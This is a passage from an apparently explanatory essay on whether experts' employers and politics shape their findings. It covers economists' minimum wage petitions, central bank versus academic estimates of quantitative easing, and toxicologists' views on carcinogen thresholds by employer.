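Economists' agreement with a statement also depends on who they think made it. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by prominent economists on a range of topics. Each statement was attributed to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream economist of a different ideology, or to no one. The researchers assigned the attributions at random without telling the participants (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Ideological bias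 and argument from authority among economists*, 2019). Participants agreed significantly less with statements that carried a less mainstream name or no name than with those that carried a mainstream one. Yet 82% had said that statements should be judged only by their content, according to Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

Paying attention to names is not necessarily a bias, since someone who cannot check a claim may sensibly give more weight to an author with a good record. In their working paper *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2019) argue that this does not explain their results. Specialists, who should need a name least, responded to it as much as non-specialists did. Removing or changing the name did not make participants less confident in their answers, and the size of the name's effect varied with participants' politics.

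These are good reasons to suspect bias, but the bias may not be purely ideological. Agreement also fell when no name was given, which left no unwelcome ideology to react against. Deference to famous mainstream economists would explain that drop just as well.

### Two letters on the minimum wage

Advocacy groups have long valued economists' signatures. In January 2014 the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, published a letter in favour of raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $10.10. The institute's president, Lawrence Mishel, and the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz started the letter, which had 75 signatures at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *75 economists call for increase in federal minimum wage* (2014). The institute and another research group then sent it to the institute's lists of economists, and the total passed 600, including seven Nobel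 laureates.

In March, on the day of a Senate hearing about the wage increase, more than 500 economists, including three Nobel laureates, published a letter against it. The National Restaurant Association, whose members employ many low-paid workers, helped write and circulate the letter without at first saying so, according to a news report reposted on Seenthis as *Industry Behind Anti-Wage-Hike Letter*. Economists received the letter under the name of Vernon Smith, one of the three laureates. Jared Bernstein, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from the National Restaurant Association Astroturf Letter* (2014), wrote that the signers had not known of the association's role. Bernstein had once worked at the Economic Policy Institute and had signed its letter, so he was not a neutral observer.

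The signers presumably agreed with the text whoever wrote it, so the association's secrecy does not make their opinions false. But the organisers on each side chose which facts to present. The letter in favour, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *Over 600 Economists Sign Letter In Support of $10.10 Minimum Wage* (2014), says that most of those who would benefit are adults in working families. The letter against, in PR Newswire's *More than 500 Economists Call for a More Comprehensive Approach* (2014), says that fewer than 20% of those beneficiaries live below the poverty line. Both statements can be true, but the letters conflict on jobs. The first says the increase would have little or no effect on employment, and the second cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of 500,000 lost jobs. An economist who expected modest job losses and still favoured the increase would have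 had trouble signing either.

The two totals are almost no evidence of how economists as a whole divide. Together the letters had a little over 1,100 signatures, equal to about 2% of the names that Jelveh and colleagues found in the membership directories. If 8,000 economists favour a policy and 2,000 oppose it, and each side's organiser stops at 500 names, one organiser needs one supporter in 16 to sign and the other needs one opponent in four. Both can manage that, and a profession divided four to one then looks evenly split. As Gordon and Dahl note, readers cannot see how hard a lobbying group had to search for its experts. The organisers of rival declarations on pandemic policy in 2020 also competed for signatures.

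When Congress later considered a $15 minimum wage, the Economic Policy Institute collected well over 100 signatures in favour (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 100 economists sign letter to President Trump and Congress*). A think tank run by a public affairs firm responded with a survey in which 74% of 197 economists opposed the increase (House Education and Labor Committee, *Industry pushes back as Congress eyes a $15 minimum wage*). A survey is better than a petition only if readers can find out whom the organisers invited and how many replied.

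### Who signed which letter

Petitions are more useful for learning what kinds of economists take each side. *Devided we stand* (2023) uses a collection of economists' petitions to argue that politically active economists divide much as American politics does. O'Neill's *Divided opinion on the Fair Minimum Wage Act of 2013* (2015) identified 943 signers of the two 2014 minimum wage letters who worked at American universities, and 56% of them had signed the letter in favour.

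After allowing for sex, location and years since graduation, labour economists were 38 percentage points more likely to support the increase than economists in most other fields, and finance specialists were 53 points less likely. Men were 30 points less likely to support it than women. Support also rose by about 6 points for every 1,000 kilometres between a signer's university and Chicago, though this effect weakened once O'Neill allowed for the other differences. Distance is also a crude measure, since Berkeley and UCLA are both in California, yet 29 of the 34 signers with Berkeley doctorates supported the increase and none of the 13 with UCLA doctorates did.

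O'Neill warns that people with strong views may be more likely to sign, so the gaps among all economists could be much smaller. Outside the universities, the supporters included economists from trade unions such as the Service Employees International Union, while the opponents included people from right-leaning think tanks such as the Hoover Institution and the American Action Forum.

Labour economists' support fits the left-leaning scores that Jelveh and colleagues gave their field, but they also know the research on minimum wages best. In the early 1990s, new studies challenged the standard view that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. O'Neill found stronger support among labour economists who received their doctorates after 1990, with no comparable change in finance or macroeconomics. The new evidence may have reached students of labour economics first, or different kinds of people may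 have chosen to study the subject, and it is impossible to tell which from the signatures.

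## Central banks judging their own bond purchases

Economists with doctorates at both central banks and universities have estimated the effects of quantitative easing (QE), a policy in which central banks buy bonds. Comparing their results shows whether affiliation affects findings on a technical question, although the central bank economists were also judging their employers' policy.

A central bank normally steers the economy through a short-term interest rate, which it cuts to encourage borrowing and spending. After the financial crisis of 2008, these rates were close to zero in many countries, which left little room for cuts. Under quantitative easing (QE), the bank creates money and uses it to buy bonds, mostly government bonds, from investors. This pushes up bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. A bond that pays £5 a year forever yields 5% to someone who buys it for £100,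 but only 4% to someone who pays £125. The Bank of Japan introduced QE in 2001 and the Bank of England began in March 2009, according to the House of Lords Library (2021). Nobody can observe how the economy would have done without QE, so researchers must estimate this with a model, and they can reasonably choose different ones.

### Fifty-four studies

For *Fifty shades of QE* (2021), Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues searched for every study released before July 2018 that estimated the effect of QE or similar policies on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area. They found 54 studies by 116 authors. Two teams independently read all the studies and recorded each one's main estimates, then compared their records.

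The researchers classified authors by their main employer when the study first appeared. About 60% worked for central banks, and they counted the rest as academics. For each study, they recorded QE's peak effect and the effect remaining at the end of the period studied. The table gives average estimates, with medians in brackets.

| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
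| Peak effect on output | 1.75% (1.53%) | 1.00% (1.00%) |
| Final effect on output | 1.06% (0.42%) | 0.48% (0.05%) |
| Peak effect on price level | 1.79% (1.17%) | 0.54% (0.40%) |
| Final effect on price level | 1.35% (0.82%) | −0.21% (0.14%) |
| Estimates of output effects that were statistically significant | 100% | 50% |
| Estimates of price effects that were statistically significant | 89% | 75% |

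For bond purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output, the average estimated peak effect on output was 0.28% in central bank economists' papers and 0.11% in academic papers. Because the purchases are the same size, the difference is not simply due to central bank economists studying bigger programmes.

The published averages imply that the academic figure of 50%, compared with 100% for central banks, rests on only about ten estimates. The two groups may also have used different standards. A result counts as significant if the range of plausible values around it excludes zero, and a 68% range is only about half as wide as a 95% range, so it excludes zero more easily. Papers written entirely by central bank economists were about 20 percentage points less likely to use the stricter 95% range, although this difference was only weakly significant.

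Fabo and colleagues also compared the wording of abstracts. They took the share of adjectives they counted as positive, such as "sizable" and "large", and subtracted the share they counted as negative, such as "negligible" and "weak". Central bank economists scored 85% of a standard deviation higher than academics. They also tended to use more favourable language when describing effects of the same size, though the evidence for this was weaker. The result depends on the researchers' own word list. Two existing lists showed no significant difference, but neither was designed for economics papers, and one of them includes "argue" as a negative word.

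### A dispute about a few large estimates

Fabo and colleagues relied on ordinary regression, which compares averages, and a few extreme values can change an average a lot. Suppose three academic papers estimate effects of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5%, and three central bank papers estimate 0.6%, 1.1% and 4.3%. The central bank average is 2.0%, twice the academic average of 1.0%, but the medians are almost the same, at 1.1% and 1.0%.

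Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, repeated the analysis with methods that give extreme estimates less weight. They disclosed an interest in the answer, since both had worked at the Bank of England and their own study of QE, which reported some of the largest effects, was among the 54. The table shows how much larger the estimated peak effect was in papers written entirely by central bank economists than in papers with no central bank authors, after allowing for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors.

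| Method | Gap for output (percentage points) | Gap for price level (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.72 (p = 0.08) | 1.28 (p = 0.01) |
| Ordinary regression without the most extreme estimates | 0.56 (p = 0.15) | 1.21 (p = 0.01) |
| Median regression | 0.29 (p = 0.59) | 0.57 (p = 0.30) |
| Regression that gives extreme estimates little or no weight | −0.12 (p = 0.90) | 0.17 (p = 0.84) |

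Weale and Wieladek made 24 such comparisons, using different measures and adjustments. Median regression reduced the gap by about half on average and left only two comparisons significant at the 5% level, where about one would be expected by chance. The last method reduced the gap by about three-quarters and left none significant. The difference in the wording of abstracts persisted under every method.

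In reply, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, argued that extreme estimates deserve less weight only if there is something wrong with them. They pointed out that a scientist studying earthquakes would not play down the biggest ones. They found no sign that the papers with the largest estimates were of poor quality. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in academic journals, and academics had cited them an average of well over 200 times each. The ten largest peak effects on output all came from papers with at least one central bank author.

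The citation average has the same weakness as the average effect of QE. Two of the five papers had 741 and 316 citations, while the other three had 40, 31 and 15. The two with the fewest citations reported the largest estimates of all. The papers reporting the smallest effects on prices were not obscure, with an average of 369 citations.

Fabo and colleagues also compared central bank and academic estimates at 19 points across their range. Central bank estimates of the peak effect on output were 1.87 percentage points higher than academic ones at the 90th percentile and 0.77 points higher at the 10th. Both gaps were significant at the 10% level, a lenient standard, but most of the others were not. Across eight measures of the effects on output and prices, the gap was positive at 151 of 152 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 152 comparisons reuse the same 54 studies.

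The two sides are partly answering different questions. The median is the better guide to whether a typical central bank economist reports larger effects than a typical academic, and on that question the evidence is weak. There is good reason to count the prominent papers in full if the question is what policymakers and newspaper readers hear. The difference in wording is the best-supported result, since Weale and Wieladek tried to overturn it and could not. Central bank papers probably report larger effects on average, but a few studies account for much of the gap, and 54 studies are too few to measure it precisely.

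### Promotion and management review

Such a gap could arise because economists tell their employers what they want to hear. To test this, Fabo and colleagues ranked central bank job titles from one to six and recorded each author's next change of job title after a QE paper appeared. Authors whose estimated peak effect on output was one standard deviation larger (about 1.2% of output) moved up an extra 0.59 of a rank on average. One full rank is a promotion such as from economist to senior economist.

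This result is fragile. It comes from 33 cases involving 27 people, and it disappears when the researchers include authors with no recorded job change within five years. They had left these authors out because online CVs are often out of date. Promotion was also not linked to estimated effects on inflation. When Weale and Wieladek recalculated the career results with a different method for measuring uncertainty, only one of 12 versions was significant at the 5% level. Yet they describe the career finding as robust in a shorter version of their paper (Weale and Wieladek, 2023).

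Even a solid link between researchers' findings and their promotions would not establish its cause. Fabo and colleagues note that employees devoted enough to their bank to slant their findings might also work harder and be promoted for that. Ability could also explain the link, if better economists both estimate the effects of QE more accurately and are promoted faster.

Managers can also affect research directly. Fabo and colleagues sent a survey to 54 heads of research at central banks and received 25 replies. One bank withdrew its reply after seeing the first public version of the paper. At 17 of the remaining 24 banks, managers at least sometimes assigned research topics. Managers reviewed every paper before release at nine banks, and the head of research always had to approve papers at 16. The board was at least sometimes involved in approval at eight.

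Much of this may be good supervision, and the survey did not ask whether managers objected to unwelcome conclusions. But 18 banks said that they at least sometimes rejected papers whose results were "not robust or not significant". Such a rule could help explain why every central bank paper reported a significant effect on output, even if no manager cared whether QE looked successful. The public would then see only a selection of the bank's research, as happens with academic research in journals. However, few of the banks that answered the survey had staff who co-wrote any of the 54 studies, so their rules may not have applied to those studies.

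The leaders of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, were unusual in publicly opposing QE. If researchers follow their managers' views, Bundesbank staff should have found weaker effects. They did for output, where their average peak estimate was 0.88 percentage points below that of academics, while the average for other euro area central banks was 0.44 points above. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated effects on output, and economists already sceptical of QE may have preferred to work there.

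Bundesbank researchers reported somewhat larger effects of QE on inflation than academics did. Fabo and colleagues note that this is compatible with the views of the Bundesbank's managers, since many German critics feared that QE would raise prices too much. But with so few papers, it is hard to see what result would have counted against that explanation.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as banks defending themselves. Fabo and colleagues found no sign that economists were more favourable to their own bank's QE than to other banks' programmes, although few papers covered more than one programme. Banks also release some research that reflects badly on them. The European Central Bank published the 2021 version of the study in its working paper series, and three of the four authors had positions at central banks. The first version was called *Fifty Shades of QE: Conflicts of Interest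 in Economic Research* (2020), but the later subtitle refers only to "comparing findings of central bankers and academics".

### Beliefs that economists bring to the job

The gap could also come from selection, without any pressure from employers. Economists who believe that governments and central banks can steer the economy may be more inclined to join a central bank, while sceptics stay in universities. Each group might then choose models that fit its existing views and find that its colleagues agree. Fabo and colleagues mention this possibility but have no data on what the economists believed before they were hired.

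Research on interest-rate decisions shows that people bring different priors into a central bank and keep them. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) studied members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They asked whether members who had lived through higher inflation were more likely to be "hawks", who favour higher rates to contain inflation, than "doves", who favour lower ones.

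The working paper version, *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2017), covers 7,350 votes at 659 meetings between 1951 and 2014. For each member, the researchers calculated the inflation forecast a person would make from inflation in their own lifetime alone, with more weight on recent years. These forecasts differed most around 1980, when the high inflation of the 1970s made up a larger part of younger members' lives. They compared members at the same meeting, who faced the same economic conditions, and controlled for age, sex, the party of the president at the time of each member's appointment, and whether the member led one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks.

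A typical difference in experience between members at the same meeting corresponded to a difference of only about 0.1 percentage points in forecast inflation. Yet a member whose forecast was higher by that amount was about a third more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of looser policy. Dissents for tighter policy made up about 4% of all votes and dissents for looser policy about 2.4%, so the changes were roughly 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points.

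Members' own inflation forecasts followed the same pattern, with a weight of about 37% on personal experience and the rest on the forecast by the Federal Reserve's staff. If the staff expected inflation of 2% and a member's experience pointed to 4%, the member would forecast about 2.7%. This suggests that experience changed members' expectations as well as how much they disliked inflation.

The most extreme case was Henry Wallich, who was born in Germany in 1914, lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s as a child, and served as a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1974 to 1986. Wallich dissented 26 times in the researchers' data, 24 of them for tighter policy. The wider pattern does not depend on his record, because the researchers accounted for his votes separately.

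Central bank colleagues probably did not cause these differences, since they cannot change the inflation someone lived through when young. But Malmendier et al. studied disagreement within one institution. An academic and a central bank economist of the same age and nationality have lived through the same inflation, so that experience cannot explain why their estimates of QE's effects differ. The study makes it plausible that priors influence highly trained economists with access to the same data, but it does not show that economists who believed in QE chose to work at central banks.

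Evidence on ordinary interest-rate policy counts against a broad version of the selection explanation. If central banks attracted economists with unusual faith in monetary policy, their studies of interest rates should also report larger effects. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, in *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*, combined 409 studies of interest-rate policy and found that those with central bank authors reported similar average effects to the rest. Central banks could still attract economists with unusual faith in QE in particular. The result is also some evidence against the idea that central bank economists habitually exaggerate what their employers can do, although banks may have felt more need to defend QE because it was new and controversial.

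Enzinger and colleagues found a larger problem, publication bias across the whole literature. They estimate that a statistically significant finding that output is lower two years after a rise in interest rates is about 35 times as likely to be published as a significant finding that it is higher. Correcting for this kind of bias cut the estimated effects of interest rates by half or more. Comparing central bank economists with academics would miss a bias both groups share, so a small gap between their findings does not mean either group is right.

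### Better information inside the banks

Central bank economists may also report larger effects because they understand QE better, since their employers designed and carried out the purchases. Industry authors who review their own product can make the same claim, and Fabo and colleagues themselves compare central banks with drug companies. They add that central banks have expertise and a strong interest in protecting their reputation for accuracy, and they do not argue that readers should discount central bank research.

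The researchers checked whether the two groups' papers differed in quality. The papers had similar publication records, and the gap between their findings was much the same when the researchers considered only published papers or gave more weight to those with more citations. But these measures reflect how other economists received the work, and a widely cited estimate can still be wrong.

Papers by central bank economists were about 32 percentage points more likely than other papers to use DSGE models, which simulate an economy from assumptions about how households and firms behave, rather than VAR models, which rely more on statistical patterns in past data. If DSGE models tend to produce larger effects, the gap in reported effects might only reflect habits of training and work. But central bank papers still reported larger effects after Fabo and colleagues accounted for the type of model.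 Method could still explain some of the gap, because two economists using the same type of model can make different assumptions.

The best way to separate these explanations would be to follow economists who move between universities and central banks, as Chinoy and Koenen followed workers who changed jobs. Even then, if economists' estimates rose after they joined a central bank, the cause could be either better information or pressure from managers. The existing studies record where authors worked when they published, which cannot distinguish these possibilities. Management review is the only explanation with direct evidence that its mechanism exists, but nobody has shown that it changed the estimates.

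### From working papers to speeches and newspapers

Officials and journalists gave the large estimates a wide audience. Fabo and colleagues searched speeches by senior central bankers for references to the papers reporting the largest effects. In 2012 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used one of these papers, produced by the Fed itself, to argue that bond purchases had provided "significant help for the economy". Its results suggested that the first two rounds of QE had raised output by almost 3% and added more than two million jobs. Bernanke's successor, Janet Yellen, cited another Fed paper in 2017. Benoît Cœuré and Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank both cited a working paper published by the ECB.

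Newspapers drew on the same research. In 2015 the Financial Times reported that "by most accounts, QE appears to have succeeded" in boosting growth and inflation. Its two examples were by Martin Weale, then a member of the Bank of England committee that voted on QE, and John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The article gave both men's positions, so readers could have noticed that its evidence came from central bankers, but "most accounts" suggested a wider range of opinion than the two examples provided.

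Andy Haldane of the Bank of England, however, called the evidence "a bit mixed and a bit murky" in a 2016 lecture where he listed ten papers, including three from the lists of largest effects. Fabo and colleagues searched only for references to papers that found large effects, so they could not tell whether officials cited papers that found small effects less often.

Some of these studies are still cited as evidence of what economists agree on. A 2026 Bank of England paper, *Are the effects of QE and tightening state contingent*, describes a "general consensus" that QE is effective at stimulating and stabilising economies. It cites three early studies in support, and two of them, including one by Weale and Wieladek, are on the lists of largest effects. Parliament has been more aware of the problem. Weale and Wieladek note that a 2021 House of Lords report on QE mentioned the comparison between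 central bank economists and academics.

Readers who relied on central bank research would have had a roughly accurate idea of whether economists thought QE worked at all, since academic papers also found, on average, a positive peak effect on output. These readers would have been more likely to overestimate how large and certain the benefit was. Academics' average estimate of the final effect on output was about half the central bank figure, and half of the academic estimates could not be distinguished from zero.

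## Toxicologists and workplace health scientists in industry, government and universities

Company toxicologists, like central bank economists, often study subjects in which their employer has a stake. If a chemical causes cancer at low doses, its maker may have to install ventilation, compensate workers or stop selling it. A government agency, by contrast, may face more criticism for allowing a dangerous chemical than for restricting a safe one.

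In the late 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed general rules for identifying and controlling carcinogens in workplaces. The hearings in 1978 lasted two months and drew more participants than any OSHA had held before, but the rules never took effect. After studying the responses to the proposal, Frances Lynn of the University of North Carolina suspected that scientists' technical assumptions depended partly on their views about regulation, and that those views were linked to where they worked. Lynn tested this by interviewing 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who measure and control workplace hazards.

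### Two questions the data could not settle

Regulators had to decide whether a substance that causes tumours in animals should count as a human carcinogen. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people to suspected carcinogens, so they rely heavily on rats and mice, whose bodies may handle a chemical differently. They also give the animals very high doses, because small groups seldom reveal rare effects. If a dose causes cancer in one animal in 1,000, a group of 50 has only about a 5% chance of containing even one case.

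Regulators also needed to know whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. People who believe in thresholds think the body can withstand small amounts of a toxic substance. The linear model assumes that one interaction with a single cell can start a cancer, so the risk falls in proportion to the dose and disappears only when the dose is zero. A regulator can set a limit below a threshold and call the workplace safe, but if no threshold exists, the regulator has to decide how much risk to accept.

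*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reprints results from a test of the industrial chemical bromoethane that show why these questions were so hard. For two years, female mice breathed air containing 0, 100, 200 or 400 parts per million of the chemical. Uterine tumours appeared in 0 of 50, 4 of 50, 5 of 47 and 27 of 48 mice respectively. The highest dose clearly causes cancer in these mice. But Slovic and colleagues also asked toxicologists whether one part per billion would be acceptable in indoor air, a level 100,000 times lower than the lowest dose tested. Under the linear model, the 8% risk at 100 parts per million implies a risk of about 0.8 in a million at one part per billion, while a threshold anywhere between those doses would make the risk zero. Even a test on a million mice could not reliably distinguish these two possibilities.

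Lynn notes that a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1983 that there was no conclusive biological evidence for either model. The Academy regarded the use of animal results to predict effects in humans as fundamental to toxicology, but it also counted close to 50 points in a typical risk assessment where scientists had to choose between several plausible options.

### Answers by employer

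Lynn selected scientists at random in and around New York, Cincinnati and parts of North Carolina, mostly from the membership lists of professional associations. No association covered physicians at all three kinds of employer, so heads of university programmes and government agencies supplied the names of their own physicians, which gave them some influence over who took part. In most categories, between 75% and 85% of those approached responded, and follow-up calls filled the remaining places. Lynn knew the hypothesis and conducted the interviews in person, though many of the questions had fixed answers and came from earlier opinion polls.

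Only 27% of industry scientists agreed that a substance shown conclusively to cause tumours in animals should be considered a human carcinogen, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government. In industry, 80% believed that carcinogens have a threshold dose below which they are safe, as did most university scientists but only 37% of government scientists. University scientists therefore sided narrowly with government scientists on animal tests and with industry scientists on low doses. This is hard to explain if only company money leads people to believe that small doses are safe.

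Lynn also compared 75 scientists' beliefs about thresholds with their votes in the 1980 presidential election. Of the 39 who voted for Ronald Reagan, 31 (79%) believed in thresholds, compared with 18 (50%) of the 36 who voted for Jimmy Carter.

Voting alone cannot explain the gap between employers. If belief in thresholds depended only on a scientist's vote, about half of government scientists would have held it even if all of them had voted for Carter, but 37% did. Votes could account for a gap of at most 29 percentage points between industry and government, but the actual gap was 43 points. This check is rough because the sample is small and a single vote is a crude measure of politics. Lynn also found that the differences between employers persisted after adjusting for age, region, religion and father's education.

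Of the scientists who believed in thresholds, 43% wanted stricter rules to protect employees from health risks such as cancer, compared with 75% of those who did not. Lynn concluded that the implications for regulation influence scientists' choice of assumptions, "either consciously or unconsciously". But scientists' assumptions could also influence their views on regulation, since someone who thinks small doses are harmless has good reason to be satisfied with existing limits. This is less likely to explain the link with voting, because few people choose a president based on their views about toxicology.

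The scientists disagreed less about what regulation should achieve. Majorities at all three kinds of employer, including 89% in industry, favoured reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. Two-thirds of industry scientists wanted to keep protections for workers as they were, while 80% of government scientists wanted stricter ones. Very few industry scientists wanted to weaken environmental regulations of any kind.

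### Toxicologists in three countries

In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States. Malmfors and Slovic then repeated much of it with other colleagues in Canada and Britain. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports that 150 of the 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology completed a questionnaire in 1993. In Britain, 312 of 857 toxicologists did so in 1994.

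The researchers asked respondents whether they agreed with two statements. The general statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The cancer statement was that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each.

| Statement and country | Industry | Universities | Government |
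|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer statement, United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Cancer statement, Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Cancer statement, Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| General statement, Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| General statement, Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept the cancer statement in every country, but they did not distrust animal tests in general. In Britain they were 15 percentage points more likely than academics to accept the general statement. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the first survey by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Neil is Kraus's later name), reports the same pattern to a lesser extent in the United States. Agreement among British industry toxicologists was 22 points lower for the cancer statement than for the general one, while among British academics it was 2 points higher.

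One explanation is that company toxicologists stop trusting a test when its result is unwelcome. There is also a respectable scientific reason to trust a negative result more than a positive one. If very high doses cause tumours that ordinary exposure would not, animal tests will produce many false positives but may seldom miss a real carcinogen. About 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risks because some of the effects occur only at high doses, and most of them did not work in industry. Agreement also fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who had no product to defend.

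The differences between employers on the cancer statement were much smaller in the later surveys. Agreement among industry toxicologists was 27 to 31 percentage points lower than among the others in the United States, 14 to 16 points lower in Canada and 6 to 10 points lower in Britain. Slovic and colleagues nonetheless describe the British industry toxicologists as "much more likely than others" to doubt that animal carcinogens cause cancer in humans. The groups were so small that chance could explain either the Canadian or the British gap taken by itself. The evidence for a real difference is that all three surveys found a gap in the same direction, as did Lynn's interviews.

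Toxicologists at different employers also did different work. In Canada, those in industry had more experience of testing products and working with human subjects, while academics spent more time on research. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry toxicologists, and women generally rated risks higher than men did. The difference in the share of women could explain only part of the gap between universities and industry. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept the cancer statement, it would produce a gap of only 3 points.

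*Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century* (Bearth, Roth and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the public in German-speaking Switzerland and specialists who assess health risks in Europe. It covered tests on cells and computer predictions as well as tests on animals. The specialists associated the newer methods with greater uncertainty, which may slow their adoption. If so, toxicologists will have the old argument about what a test can show over these methods too. The study compared specialists with the public, so it does not update the comparisons between employers, which are now more than 30 years old.

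### The same hazard with and without its name

In *The Interplay of Science, Values, and Experiences Among Scientists*, Carlo, Lee and colleagues (1992) tested whether scientists judge a hazard only by the evidence in front of them, which surveys of scientists at different employers cannot show. They ran a telephone experiment with 1,461 epidemiologists, toxicologists, physicians and general scientists. Each participant heard a description of dioxin (an industrial contaminant), radon (a radioactive gas that can build up in homes) or second-hand tobacco smoke. The researchers named the substance to half of them and called it Substance X, Y or Z to the rest.

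| Judgement | Substance named | Substance not named |
|---|---|---|
| Dioxin is a serious environmental health hazard | 51% | 42% |
| Radon is an environmental health hazard | 91% | 78% |
| Second-hand smoke is an environmental health hazard | 88% | 66% |
| Second-hand smoke is a serious environmental health hazard | 70% | 33% |
| Background exposure to second-hand smoke requires public health intervention | 85% | 41% |
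| Above-background exposure to second-hand smoke requires public health intervention | 90% | 74% |

The difference for dioxin could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the others almost certainly are not. Carlo and colleagues suggest that scientists' values and experiences may influence their judgements. But a scientist who hears the name "tobacco smoke" can also recall studies that the description left out, and it would be odd to ignore them. If the description made the evidence sound weaker than it was, naming the substance would have a large effect even on well-informed scientists with no bias.

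The result therefore depends on how the descriptions were worded, so it matters who paid for the experiment. SourceWatch's *George Carlo (Doc Index)*, which indexes tobacco company documents, reports that the cigarette maker Philip Morris commissioned and paid for the experiment through a public relations firm, the Newman Partnership. By this account, the aim was to show that scientists who warned about second-hand smoke were biased, but the published paper named the Institute for Regulatory Policy in Washington as the funder. SourceWatch is openly hostile to Carlo and describes the page as unfinished, so its claims about motives need particular caution.

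Better evidence links the company to the institute. *Second hand smoke and risk assessment*, by Hirschhorn and Bialous, uses company documents to show that Philip Morris was paying the institute $25,000 a month in 1993, the year after the experiment appeared. The company saw the institute as an ally in its campaign against the US Environmental Protection Agency's methods of assessing risk. Hirschhorn and Bialous do not discuss the experiment, so the claim that Philip Morris commissioned it rests on SourceWatch's reading of the documents.

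Even if tobacco money paid for the experiment, the random assignment would still show that the names changed the scientists' answers. But a sponsor hoping to show prejudice against tobacco smoke would benefit from a description that made Substance X sound mild. The experiment is good evidence that scientists draw on more than the facts read to them, but it does little to show that they are wrong to do so.

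### Whether employers changed scientists' minds

Neither Lynn nor the researchers who surveyed toxicologists questioned the same people before and after they took a job. Suppose industry and government each recruited 100 people from a graduating class in which 58% believed in thresholds. For their views to match the figures in Lynn's interviews, 22 of the industry recruits would have to adopt the belief and 21 of the government recruits would have to give it up. But if graduates chose employers that suited their views, the same figures could arise without anyone changing their mind, and interviews conducted years later would look the same in both cases.

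If employers gradually changed people's minds, the gap should be wider among older staff, who have usually worked there longer. Lynn found that age did not significantly alter the effect of the employer, but a sample of 136 is too small to detect a modest difference, and age is a poor measure of years in a job. Even with a better measure, a wider gap among long-serving staff might just mean that dissenters had left.

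The British toxicologists' ratings of everyday hazards give more reason to suspect sorting. Academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk from prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, as one would expect if companies' interests shaped their staff's opinions. But the gap was just as wide for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, and chemical and drug companies gain little if their toxicologists worry less about suntanning. People who worry less about risk in general may be more willing to work in industry, although the larger share of men there could also explain part of the gap.

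The political differences probably predate the jobs. Among the industry scientists Lynn interviewed, 74% had voted for Reagan. Chinoy and Koenen found that a new workplace had no detectable effect on the politics of people who already belonged to a party. But a hygienist who spends years measuring low exposures in a factory and sees few sick workers might come to believe that exposure below some threshold is harmless, even though cancers caused by chemicals can take decades to appear and sick workers often leave.

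So there was probably some selection, but the surveys don't show how much employers also influenced toxicologists' views. Researchers could find out by surveying toxicology students before their first job and again several years later, or by following toxicologists who change employers, as others have done with physicians.

### Thin evidence and the effect of the employer

Lynn concluded that scientists' choices are closely linked to their politics where no data can distinguish between the options. Neil and colleagues similarly call the bias they found among industry toxicologists "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Their reasoning follows from how evidence affects people with different priors.

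Strong evidence should narrow a disagreement between scientists, whatever caused it. Suppose an industry scientist thinks it 80% likely that a chemical has a threshold, and a government scientist thinks it 37% likely. If a study's results are equally probable with or without a threshold, neither scientist should change their view, and they remain 43 percentage points apart. If the results are 20 times as probable without a threshold, the first scientist should drop to about 17% and the second to about 3%. If they are 100 times as probable, the two should drop to about 4% and 1%.

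The bromoethane test gives some support for this. The researchers asked British toxicologists to classify its results, without naming the chemical, and compared their answers with those of an official American panel. Uterine tumours appeared in 27 of 48 female mice at the highest dose and in none of the unexposed females. The panel called this clear evidence of cancer, and 71% of the toxicologists agreed. Lung tumours appeared in 15 of 50 male mice at the highest dose and in 7 of 50 unexposed males. The panel called this evidence equivocal. The toxicologists divided mainly between "clear", "some" and "equivocal", and only 28% chose the panel's answer. Only eight of the 312 toxicologists matched the panel on all four groups of animals.

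These figures show that toxicologists disagree more when the data are less clear, but Slovic and colleagues did not break them down by employer. Lynn did not report answers to a settled scientific question for comparison. The British survey's question about cigarette smoking comes close to one. About 80% of toxicologists rated smoking a high risk, and it was not among the hazards on which toxicologists with different employers differed by more than 15 points. This is partly because a large gap is less possible when nearly everyone agrees, but it does show that working in industry did not stop toxicologists from accepting a well-established danger. Gordon and Dahl's panel of economists also disagreed less on questions with a large literature.

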